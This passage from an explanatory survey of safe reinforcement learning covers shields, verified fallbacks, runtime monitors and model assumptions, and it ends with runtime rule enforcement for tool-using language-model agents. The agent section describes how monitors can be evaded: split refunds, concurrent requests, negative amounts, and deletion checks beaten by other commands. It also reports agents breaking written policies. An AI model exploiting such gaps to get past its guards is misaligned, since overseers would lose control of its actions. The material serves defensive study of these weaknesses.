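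Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, keep a hand-made controller in the policy for good. If N(s) is the network's action and P(s) is the controller's, the system carries out a weighted average:

u(s) = (N(s) + w·P(s)) / (1 + w).

With w = 4, the deployed action is 80 percent the controller's output P(s) and 20 percent the learned policy's output N(s). This weighted average is the u that minimises |u − N(s)|² + w|u − P(s)|², so the method in effect penalises moving away from the controller. But the penalty applies to the deployed action, and training cannot change its formula.

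The average was mainly meant to make learning more reliable, since it divides the variance that training introduces into the policy by (1 + w)². It can also preserve stability. Cheng and colleagues treat the network as a disturbance and choose a controller that can withstand disturbances up to a known size.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose s is the distance from a target, the system drifts away by itself, and the action u is added to the drift, so that ds/dt = s + u. The controller is P(s) = −3s. Let e = N(s) − P(s) be the difference between the network and the controller. The average is then P(s) + e/(1 + w), which gives

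ds/dt = −2s + e/(1 + w).

If e always lies between −C and C, the system moves back towards the target whenever it is further away than C/(2(1 + w)). For C = 10 and w = 4, this distance is 1. A system that starts within 1 of the target therefore stays there, whatever the network learns, as long as the code keeps e between −10 and 10. With w = 0, the distance is 5, so the guarantee is weaker.

For systems with several variables, Cheng and colleagues use a Lyapunov function and require it to decrease even with the worst contribution from the network and from errors in the environment model. The system then settles in a region whose radius has the form aD + bC/(1 + w), where D is a bound on the model error, C is the largest difference between the network and the controller, and a and b depend on the controller. Increasing w, the weight on the controller, makes the region smaller but leaves the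 network less room to find a better policy.

In a cart-pole test, the controller came from a crude model with errors of about 60 percent in the masses and lengths. The mixed policy learned faster than the network alone, did best with w around 4, and stayed closer to the balance point as w increased. Pre-training a network on the controller and then dropping the controller gave worse and less consistent results. The mixed policy also improved results in car-following and on the TORCS race track, but the hand-made controllers in those two tests were not the type the stability theorem requires.

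In one version, the algorithm lowers w in states where the network predicts its future reward accurately. This version had the best lap times in TORCS. However, a network can predict its reward accurately and still be unsafe. A proof for this version would have to assume the smallest w that the algorithm can choose, which may be close to 0.

Averaging the actions of a hand-made controller and the network suits rules about staying near a target. It can fail for rules about avoiding obstacles, because if the controller steers left while the network steers right, the average drives straight into the obstacle.

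### REVEL: a verified fallback that improves during training

Anderson and colleagues avoid this problem in REVEL by choosing one action or the other instead of mixing them. Even a shield with a fixed fallback program would keep the rule throughout training, but the designer has to build that program before learning starts, and its invariant may cover only a small part of the safe states.

Suppose the cart's designer has proved only a cautious invariant, that constant braking stays within d ≥ v². The shield then lets a cart at speed 3 hold its speed only at distances of 12 or more, although the invariant φ used so far allows it from 6. At distances from 6 to 11, the shield needlessly stops the network from holding speed, so the learner never observes the reward for doing so.

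REVEL updates the shield as learning progresses. Like Zhu and colleagues' shielded system, it combines a network f with a fallback program g and an inductive invariant φ for g. In state s, its policy is:

if every possible next state under f(s) lies in φ, then use f(s), else use g(s).

"Possible" refers to a worst-case environment model, which gives a set of next states that must include everything the real environment could do. The designer supplies this model and a first safe program. REVEL then repeats three steps:

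1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current program g, and combine it with g and φ in the policy above.
2. Update: improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving g and φ unchanged.
3. Project: search for a new program that imitates the improved policy and has its own proof of safety.

This is PROPEL's alternation between programs and networks with a safety proof added to each program.

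Like other shields, this one checks the network's actions and needs a proof only about the program's actions, so the update step can change the weights of f in any way. This matters because training produces a new network after every update, and the verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify any of their networks within half an hour.

The verifier only has to handle the programs, which divide the state space into regions and use one linear formula in each. To improve a program, the algorithm splits a region in two and fits a formula to the policy in each half. It then looks for a box of values around the current coefficients in which the verifier can prove every formula safe. It adjusts the coefficients to imitate the policy better, moves them back into the box if they have left it, and computes a new box. Over many steps the program can change a lot, and the verifier never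 has to examine all possible programs at once.

### How overrides slow the learning

Whenever the program acts, the outcome does not depend on what the network proposed, so the learner gets no useful information about the proposal. Anderson and colleagues include this in a bound on the average cost of the programs that REVEL produces over T rounds. As in PROPEL's theorem, cost is the negative of reward. The average exceeds the cost of the best program by at most the order of

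σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

The first two terms are the same as in the PROPEL bound. In the third, ζ is the largest probability that the shield has to intervene, and L measures how quickly the cost gradient can change between policies. This term halves if the shield intervenes half as often.

The last step of the published proof drops a constant that does not shrink with ζ, but a simpler argument repairs the proof. The gradient that REVEL uses differs from the true one only through the decisions in which the program acts. Those are at most a fraction ζ of all decisions, and the proof already limits how much each one can contribute, so the total error is at most proportional to ζ. Like PROPEL's theorem, the bound also assumes a convex cost. If the assumptions fail, the programs may perform poorly, but REVEL remains safe because its check and invariant do not depend on the bound or its assumptions.

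### Ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two algorithms that rely on incentives. They penalised DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, for each violation. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep violations within a limit, which the researchers lowered from 25 to 1. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO, and the share of REVEL's training time spent building new shields.

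| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL's time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 97% |
| Obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
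| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 79% |

Each of the two algorithms broke the rule in eight of the ten benchmarks. CPO was far safer than the other algorithm in car racing but far less safe on the pendulum. REVEL's construction rules out such violations as long as the worst-case model is correct.

REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven benchmarks. It outperformed a fixed shield on four, with large gains on mountain-car and the noisy road. In the cruise-control test, where a car has to follow another closely, the DDPG and CPO policies shown in the paper braked too late and crashed. The policy with the fixed shield braked earliest, and REVEL's policy got closer to the car ahead before braking safely.

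The proofs were slow. REVEL built only five new shields in each run, yet on eight of the benchmarks this took between 74 and 97 percent of the training time. The obstacle benchmarks took seven to nine hours in total. The shields for the pendulum and cruise control, which have simpler safety rules, took only a minute or two. The researchers also had to write each worst-case model by hand, replacing curves with straight-line upper and lower bounds. The guarantee in these experiments covers only a fixed number of steps.

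### What a shielded learner finds out about danger

A shield changes the data the policy learns from. At d = 6 and v = 4, the cart's shield allows only braking. If the network proposes holding its speed or speeding up, the shield brakes instead, so the next state and reward are the same as if the network had proposed braking. If the learning algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, all three actions appear equally good, and what the network has learned at greater distances may even lead it to favour speeding up.

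The shield maps different unsafe proposals to one safe action, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Adding a crash penalty to the reward does not help, because a learner restricted to safe actions never receives the penalty, as *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out.

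The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the reward to the action the system carried out. The cart's learner would then find out the correct reward for braking at d = 6 and v = 4. But it would still have no data on the other two actions, or on states that the shield prevents it from entering, such as d = 5 and v = 4. The textbook warns that a policy trained this way may come to rely on the shield.

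A policy doesn't need to learn the rule itself if its shield stays on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under the usual conditions for convergence, a learner with no knowledge of the rule still reaches the best safe policy if its shield prevents all violations, intervenes no more than necessary, and runs in both training and deployment. *FAITH* (2026) accordingly leaves safety out of the task reward and deploys the policy and shield together. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained with their shields learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, and the paper calls using the same shield in training and deployment critical.

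Training without a shield does not reliably teach the rule. Pranger and Könighofer tested this in a grid world where agents crossed slippery ground near lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agents violated the rule only a few times.

### Removing the shield after training

A designer may still want to deploy the policy alone, for example because the shield is slow or needs information available only in a simulator. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers can discard the shield once training has found an optimal policy. This is sound if the result is a fixed table that gives an allowed action for every state the system can reach. The conclusion does not follow for a network that relied on the shield to block or replace some of its choices, because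 without the shield the network may choose actions whose consequences were absent from its training.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or one another. A central shield corrected the robots' actions during training, and no collisions occurred. One reason to remove the shield is the time it takes to run. For 20 robots, computing the correction took 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

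The first method in the table is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that here credited rewards to the actions the robots proposed. The second, implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns only from the actions the robots carried out. The researchers then added distillation, in which they placed simulated robots in artificial states close to a collision, computed the shield's action there, and trained the network to imitate it. No robot had to carry out a dangerous action. The table shows the share of test runs with a collision after the researchers removed the shield.

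| Training | 3 robots, as in training | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

The SAC robots all reached their goals in the three-robot test, so they had learned the task but not the rule. Learning from the executed actions prevented most collisions among three robots, but it did not reduce collisions in a crowd, where the robots met situations missing from their data. Distillation made the largest difference. Rewards helped more robots reach their goals in the crowded test but also led to more collisions.

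Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a different remedy. They keep the shield during training but also reward the network for proposing actions that need no correction, so two proposals can earn different rewards even if the shield turns them into the same action. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a shield. But their safety theorem applies to a controller that already meets the safety condition, and they do not prove that the trained network does. When Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the method to three robots with momentum, a harder problem than the one it was designed for, between 23 and 67 percent of runs had a collision.

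Gadipudi and colleagues also derive a condition under which their policy is safe without the shield. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle beyond a safety margin ρ, so the robot collides only if h falls below −ρ. The shield limits the speed of approach to αh, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the margin. If the network alone exceeds this limit by at most ν, h can fall no faster than αh + ν. That rate is zero at h = −ν/α, so h never drops below that value, and the robot cannot collide if ν is less than αρ. With α = 2 per second and ρ = 0.1 metres, the network may exceed the limit by up to 0.2 metres per second.

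As with a network copied from a program, this works only if the bound holds in every state the robot reaches. Distillation reduces only the average error over sampled states, so the researchers also assume that the deployed robots enter no region more than K times as often as the training samples did. This lets them calculate an upper limit on the probability of a collision. If K = 4 and the typical (root-mean-square) excess speed is 0.01 metres per second, the limit is 1 percent per step for each obstacle. At 20 steps per second, this adds up to 100 percent after five seconds, so the calculation gives no guarantee for longer runs. It also covers only robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, as in the table, the researchers rely on tests.

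Those tests went well under the training conditions. With sensors that detected only nearby objects, the distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs, 300 in each of six settings. For each setting, 300 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 1 percent. Policies that received the positions of everything in the arena collided in 7 to 8 percent of runs in the most crowded setting, where they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles.

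## What does the proof assume about the world and the rule?

Every guarantee described so far is conditional. The proof shows that the system obeys the rule if certain premises are true, and some of these premises are claims about brakes, sensors and computers that mathematics alone cannot establish. For the cart, with its invariant φ and constant braking as the fallback, they are:

- Environment model: braking always lowers the speed by 1, and the cart does nothing else that the model leaves out.
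- Starting states: every run begins inside φ.
- Sensing: the controller reads the true d and v.
- Timing: the controller decides at every step, and its action takes effect in that step.
- Faithful code: the deployed program computes what the proved program computes.
- The rule: it forbids what the designer wants to prevent.

Software tools can largely ensure that the running code matches the proof, though the proof's other assumptions are harder to secure. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a tool by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues that turns a controller proved safe in KeYmaera X into an executable program. The original proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so VeriPhy calculates with intervals and proves these calculations correct in a second proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. A verified checker also rechecks the proofs exported from KeYmaera X,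 so the user has to trust less software.

### Two crashes that the proof allows

The proof correctly shows that constant braking is safe from d = 6 and v = 4, but it assumes that the brakes work on every step. Suppose wear makes them work only on every second step. If they work on the first step, the cart moves to d = 3 at speed 3. They fail on the next step, so the cart reaches d = 0 still at speed 3, and one step later it has gone through the wall to d = −2. If they fail on the first step, the cart moves to d = 2 at speed 4, and one step later it is at d = −1.

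A designer who knew about the fault could prove a different invariant. In the worst case, the cart covers v cells before the brakes first respond and then moves at each lower speed for two steps. This adds up to v + v(v − 1) = v² cells, so from speed 4 the cart needs 16 cells to stop instead of 6.

Even if the cart works perfectly, the rule can fail to protect the wall. Suppose the designer writes "brake whenever d is 3 or less" for that purpose. A policy starts from rest at d = 14 and speeds up four times, which takes it to d = 13, 11, 8 and 4. It then holds its speed of 4 and reaches d = 0, where the rule applies for the first time. The policy brakes, but the cart goes through the wall at speed 3. A verifier would correctly report that the policy obeys the rule, and a shield built for the rule would never have intervened.

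The rule ignores speed, and raising the threshold is a poor fix. To cover speeds up to 10, the threshold would have to be 54, and nearly every cart that obeyed it would stop short of the wall and never move again. A rule about the outcome, that d must never fall below 0, avoids this mistake because proving it requires accounting for speed. But a designer can also leave something out of an outcome rule, as Andre and Russell did when they assumed their mail robot would patrol. The methods below compare the world with the model, so they cannot detect a rule that fails to express what the designer meant.

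### Checking the model while the system runs

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that every model deviates from the real world, and that "all bets are off" if the system does not fit the model. Their method therefore generates monitors that compare each step of the real system with the model.

Their example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, and f may be at most (m − x)/ε. From the model, ModelPlex derives three monitors:

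- The controller monitor checks that the chosen flow is within these limits before the valves move. If it is not, a flow that is proved safe replaces it, as in a shield.
- The model monitor checks the last step. The new level must equal the old level plus f times the elapsed time, and no more than ε seconds may have passed.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next decision even if the real flow differed from the chosen one by up to a stated amount.

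Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and contains 99.5, and the controller chooses the flow once a second. The controller monitor allows a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, the prediction monitor allows only 0.4. If the controller makes its next decision a second late, a flow of 0.5 raises the level to 100.5 litres and the tank overflows.

Monitoring the safety rule itself would be simpler but would raise the alarm too late, when the tank is already overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer also warn against writing the monitors by hand, because it is easy to forget, for instance, that a condition must hold at both the start and the end of a step. ModelPlex derives each monitor's formula with a theorem prover. The resulting monitors may raise false alarms, but as long as the model monitor is satisfied, the safety proof applies to the present run.

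### What to do when the model fails

On the cart with faulty brakes, a model monitor would detect the first failure. Braking from d = 6 and v = 4 should lead to d = 3 and v = 3, but the sensors report d = 2 and v = 4. By then, no action can stop the cart in time.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove what a fallback can achieve after a violation. A bad control decision can be replaced before it reaches the motors, which always keeps the system in its invariant. But a monitor can detect a physical deviation from the model only through its effects, which can't be undone. The theorem for this case requires the fallback to act from the moment the deviation begins, one step before the monitor can detect it. Safety during that step requires a prediction monitor, which needs a known limit on how far the world can deviate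 from the model.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, respond very differently to a failed model. Their algorithm, justified speculative control, restricts a learner to verified actions as long as the last step fitted the model. After a step that did not fit, the learner may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. They prove that the learner never reaches an unsafe state if the model is accurate and the agent observes the whole state.

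They tested it on a simple form of adaptive cruise control, in which a car should neither hit the car ahead nor lose it. In a second version, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 percent, which the model did not allow for. The table shows what the policies did from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
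|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With random shifts | justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With random shifts | ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem's premise is false in the third row, so the five crashes there do not contradict it. When the shifts had a probability of 50 percent, crashes rose to 41. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model lowered the count to 34.

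The policy with no crashes still lost the car ahead from 96 percent of the starting states. The rule in the proof forbids collisions but does not require the car to keep up, so a policy that always drops back satisfies it. Better training might have fixed this, but the proof does not guarantee that the car will keep up.

Letting the learner speculate does little harm after a single jolt, because the restriction returns as soon as a step fits the model again. It is a worse choice when a fault lasts. If the cart's brakes have just failed, the algorithm lets the cart speed up when it should keep trying to brake.

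### Keeping several models at once

In later work, the safety guarantee holds despite some errors in the model. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a list of candidates, each with its own verified controller. The learner may take only actions that all the remaining candidates allow. After each step, the algorithm deletes every candidate that is inconsistent with what happened.

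If the true model is on the list, the system is always safe. The true model is consistent with every observation, so the algorithm never deletes it. The true model's controller therefore allows every action the system takes, and the safety proof for that model covers the whole run.

For the cart, the brakes might always work in one candidate and work every second step in another. At speed 4, the cart has to start at least 16 cells from the wall to satisfy both. Two steps of braking are then enough to tell which candidate is right. If the brakes fail once, the first is ruled out. If they work twice in a row, the second is ruled out and the cart can use the less cautious invariant φ again. Fulton and Platzer also describe a learner that deliberately runs such experiments by preferring safe actions whose results would distinguish the candidates. If some safe action can always rule out each wrong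 candidate, the probability that any of them remains approaches zero.

If the brakes work only every third step, both candidates are wrong, and the algorithm deletes both after two failures in a row. As printed, the algorithm then lets the learner take any action, because no candidate is left to rule one out. A real system would need a fallback, but no proof would cover it.

Designers can derive some candidates and their proofs from a verified model using Fulton and Platzer's model updates, which change the model's equations and adapt its controller and proof to match. One update turns a fixed obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller stays clear of the whole circle. Another adds a disturbance to the motion.

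They tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, their learner never crashed, while justified speculative control crashed 204 times. The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test its main premise, because the true factor was among the candidates. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof does not cover the Python code. VeriPhy closes this kind of gap.

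### Learning the model from data

In a random environment, the designer has to know probabilities, and estimates of them have errors. If an action never led to a crash in 1,000 samples, its estimated risk is 0, but a 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.37 percent. To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent across 10,000 transitions, each interval must be wider, and this one extends to about 1.3 percent.

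Hamel-De le Court and colleagues base their violation budgets on such intervals. For their shield, they assume that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals at every step. They prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit on violations.

No number of samples can show that an unseen outcome is impossible. The designer therefore has to add an assumption about the world, either a list of all possible transitions or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have.

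In tests on three kinds of environment, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, these shields met the safety requirement. Shields built from plain estimates often missed it when there were few or moderate numbers of samples, but they were less cautious. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, rewards came close to those under a shield with exact probabilities. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so the proof is much better evidence than the measurements.

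The samples came from a simulator, where the researchers could try every action in every state. Doing this on a real machine would mean trying the actions that the shield should prevent. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore collect the data during training. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, their algorithm updates its estimates of these probabilities and uses them to build a new shield.

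Early in training, a cautious shield can block the exploration that would show an action to be safe, so the agent bypasses the shield and picks a random action in 5 percent of its steps. Training therefore has no safety guarantee. The finished shield limits the risk of each decision, but Heck and colleagues showed that this does not limit the risk of a whole run.

The method still prevented many accidents. In a task with rewards close to a dangerous gravity well, 99.2 percent of the final policy's runs were unsafe without a shield and about 4 percent with the adaptive one, while the average reward fell from 30 to 8. In an aircraft task, though, 8.3 percent of runs were unsafe with a threshold of 5 percent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent gathered data early about a mediocre route, which the shield then rated safer than unexplored ones. The shield therefore kept the agent on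 that route, although a better one may have existed.

### When the agent sees only an estimate

All these methods still require accurate information about the controller's current state, but the designer can allow for sensor error if it has a known limit. Mitsch and Platzer extend their monitors to this case. If the cart's distance reading can be wrong by one cell either way, the shield subtracts one from the reading before applying its test. Holding a speed of 3 then requires a reading of 7 instead of 6. The cart remains safe but may stop a cell or two short of the wall.

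A neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no such limit on its error, because it may occasionally misread an image completely. A proof about true states then shows only that the action is right if the estimate is right. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines verified constraints with learning from images and allows for one common type of noise in object detection. The paper calls absolute safety with untrusted perception "epistemologically challenging".

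The network can represent uncertainty by outputting a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses labelled examples to make these sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The shield then allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the cart's speed is 3 and the set contains the distances 5 and 7, the cart has to brake.

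At 95 percent, the set may still miss the true state in 50 of 1,000 images. The safety property that the paper aims for also covers only one action at a time and assumes that perception will be perfect afterwards. In a case study of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the shield reduced the probability of reaching unsafe states, compared with shields that used only the network's single best estimate.

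The 95 percent is an average over the labelled examples, and it can be different over the situations the policy encounters. Suppose the sets are right 99 percent of the time far from the wall and 60 percent of the time near it, and one labelled example in ten comes from near the wall. The average is then 95 percent. If the policy spends half its time near the wall, the average drops to about 80 percent, although the camera and the network have not changed.

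Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this by estimating the error rates separately for each true state, with an interval around each rate. Their shield tracks the probability of each state, given everything the agent has observed and done, and calculates with the least favourable rates in the intervals.

Suppose the cart moves at speed 3 and its distance is equally likely to be 5 or 7. Holding its speed is safe only at 7. The camera reports 7, which it does 90 to 98 percent of the time when the distance is 7 and 2 to 14 percent of the time when it is 5. The midpoints of these ranges give a probability of 0.94/(0.94 + 0.08), or about 92 percent, that the distance is 7. The least favourable values give 0.90/(0.90 + 0.14), or about 87 percent. If the designer requires a 90 percent probability of safety, a shield that uses the midpoints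 lets the cart hold its speed, while one like Scarbro and Mangal's, which uses the least favourable values, makes it brake.

The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high confidence if the true error rates lie within the intervals. The shield and its variants improved safety over existing methods on four benchmarks. However, the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing all of them, does not have the same guarantee. The intervals also reflect the conditions in which the images were taken, so if the data come from clear days, fog can push the true error rates outside them.

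### What verifiers cannot decide

Even if every premise is true, no verifier can decide for every controller program whether it will ever drive the cart through the wall. Given any program P, someone could write a controller that keeps the cart parked while it runs P and drives through the wall if P finishes. A verifier that worked for every controller could therefore determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

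Hybrid systems, which combine program steps with continuous motion, have the same problem even if the program has almost no memory, because a single real number can serve as a counter of unlimited size. If the number 1/2ⁿ represents a count of n, halving it adds one to the count and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program.

These results rule out a method that works for every system, but not proofs about particular systems. The designer can choose a fallback that is easy to verify, such as constant braking. For a finite system, a computer can in principle check every state. Tools for infinite or very large systems are usually sound but incomplete. Like the verifiers for trees described earlier, they may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

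Many tools also look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. At d = 5 and v = 4, braking takes the cart to d = 2 and then to d = 0, so a two-step check finds nothing wrong, but the third step takes the cart through the wall. Brorholt and colleagues built a task to show this effect, in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, it allowed the risky road and 40.1 percent of runs were unsafe, whereas no runs were unsafe when it looked ahead 100 steps or more.

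A limited look-ahead gives as strong a guarantee as an unlimited one if the system can reach a safe resting state within it. A cart with a top speed of 10 can stop within 10 steps and then stay where it is, so if a 10-step check finds a way to stop before a wall, the cart can remain safe forever. Without such a resting state, looking further ahead may not improve the guarantee. For shields with a risk threshold of λ per action, the conformal shield paper proves that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that perception is perfect and the shield never runs out of allowed actions. The length of the look-ahead does not appear in this bound.

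### The case against physical guarantees

A sceptic can argue that none of this guarantees how a physical machine will behave. Engineers learn how brakes behave by testing them, and tests give limited confidence. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the brakes do not behave as the model assumes, the proof alone cannot assure safety with a probability above 99.9 percent. The remedies also depend on assumptions about the world. ModelPlex requires a limit on how far the world deviates from the model, off-model learning requires the true model to be on its list, and robust shields require the true probabilities to lie inside their intervals. The most dangerous deviation may be one that nobody thought to include. Mitsch and Platzer themselves call it "an annoying fact of physics" that no model of the real system is ever quite perfect.

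Part of this objection applies equally to testing. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out that without a model, tests show only what happened in the cases tried. To predict anything else, an engineer has to assume that new cases resemble the old ones, which is also a premise about the world and usually a vaguer one than the proof's.

A model can also be true without being exact. No train brakes at exactly 1 metre per second squared, but every train in a fleet may brake at 0.9 or more. For this reason, ModelPlex counts a system as fitting its model if the system reaches only states that the model allows. So although all models deviate from reality, a proof that assumes braking of at least 0.9 can still apply to real trains, unlike one that assumes exactly 1. Assuming weaker braking requires a larger safety margin, such as the 222 metres instead of 200 in the earlier train example.

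The premises are also easier to test than the policy's behaviour. A technician can measure the brakes on an empty track, and the result still applies after the policy is retrained, whereas tests of the policy need repeating after every update.

These replies are convincing for trains and water tanks, whose safety depends on a few measurable quantities. They are much weaker for a car in city traffic. A model that lets other drivers and pedestrians do anything physically possible may be true, but it could leave the car with no safe action except to stay parked. A narrower model lets the car drive, but people may do things the model excludes. In one of Fulton and Platzer's tests, a car had to avoid a pedestrian, and the model assumed that the pedestrian would either stay on the pavement or enter the road within a marked crossing. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who steps out anywhere else.

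## Can rules in code bind language-model agents?

A language model that uses tools is also a learned policy. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes it as a function from the user's instruction and the agent's current state to the next action. Developers train such models on text, then often use reinforcement learning to reward them for completing tasks. A shop that uses one to answer customers can't find its refund rules in the model's weights, just as it couldn't with a smaller network.

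Each action is either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "refund $60 to customer 17" that ordinary software carries out. The state includes the conversation, everything the agent has read and the company's databases. Nobody can list all these states or write down how a customer will reply, so no environment model is complete, and a computer can't work out which states are safe as it can for the cart. Designers therefore mostly write rules about tool calls and put a shield between the model and its tools. The shield relies on database entries and records of past calls instead of predictions about the world.

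### Rules in the prompt

The usual alternative is to put the rules in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works using, among other tests, the airline part of τ²-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to book, change or cancel flights under a written company policy. With the rules only in the prompt, 52 percent of GPT-4o's tasks involved breaking at least one rule that code could have checked. For GPT-5, the figure was 20 percent, and another 10 percent of tasks were unclear.

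Checks in code removed these violations by construction. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, and an in-car assistant improved from 59 to 72 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining the refusal prompts the agent to try something allowed. Newer models probably break fewer rules, but a model that rarely breaks rules is still not bound by them. Having a second language model check the first doesn't bind it either. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its system, which works this way, as "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee".

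### Two refunds of $60

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that can enforce rules on what an agent does. AWS explains that the service checks every call that passes through its gateway, outside the agent's own code. It refuses any call that no rule permits, whatever the model was trained to do. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The rule in plain English lets only the user John process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The Cedar code permits a call if the username is "John" and the amount is below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the English rule allows.

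The shop presumably wants a person to review any large payout. But the agent can refund $60 twice for the same broken lamp. Both calls obey the rule, and the customer receives $120 without approval. A Cedar policy can't prevent this on its own, because its result depends only on information supplied with the current request.

The repair is to keep a running total S for each customer of all refunds made without approval. When the agent requests a refund of r dollars, with r above 0, the monitor allows it without approval only if

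S + r ≤ 100,

and then adds r to S. The first refund brings S to 60. The second would bring it to 120, so it needs approval. *APEX* (2026), a system for payments by agents, has the same kind of check: it blocks a payment if the amount already spent that day plus the new amount exceeds the daily budget.

The condition S ≤ 100 is an inductive invariant because S starts at 0 and changes only when the monitor allows a refund without approval, after which it is still at most 100. The proof needs no model of customers or of the language model, because S is stored in the monitor's memory and only the monitor's code changes it. This makes rules about totals and past calls well suited to agents in open-ended environments.

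The proof is about S, though, which can differ from the amount of money actually paid. If the monitor updates S only after the bank confirms a payment, an agent that sends both $60 requests at once passes both checks while S is still 0. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs and keeping it if the outcome is unknown.

Without the condition that r is above 0, a "refund" of −$60 would bring S back to 0 and allow another $60 refund. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, had this type of error. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts when an agent handed part of its budget to a helper, which increased the first agent's allowance. The library now rejects negative amounts. It also subtracts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that created it, so the two can't spend the same money. If each helper kept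 a separate total, two of them could pay the customer $60 each.

The rule can fail to serve its purpose even when the total is correct. For example, a customer with two accounts has two separate totals, and neither includes a voucher issued through a different tool.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Each rule in *AgentSpec* has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as a money transfer. The check is a set of conditions, such as "the recipient is not a family member". The last part sets the response if the conditions hold: stop, ask the user, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. The software connects to LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, and applies the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

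Wang and colleagues tested rules in code on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 percent of risky programs in a coding test and kept a simulated car within the law in five of eight situations.

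The paper defines precisely how rules take effect, but it doesn't prove that a condition, which is an ordinary Python function, detects what its name suggests. For example, its suggested check for file deletion searches the agent's program for a particular delete command. Python has several other ways to delete a file, so every program could satisfy the rule while some still delete files.

### Agent-C: rules about order and records

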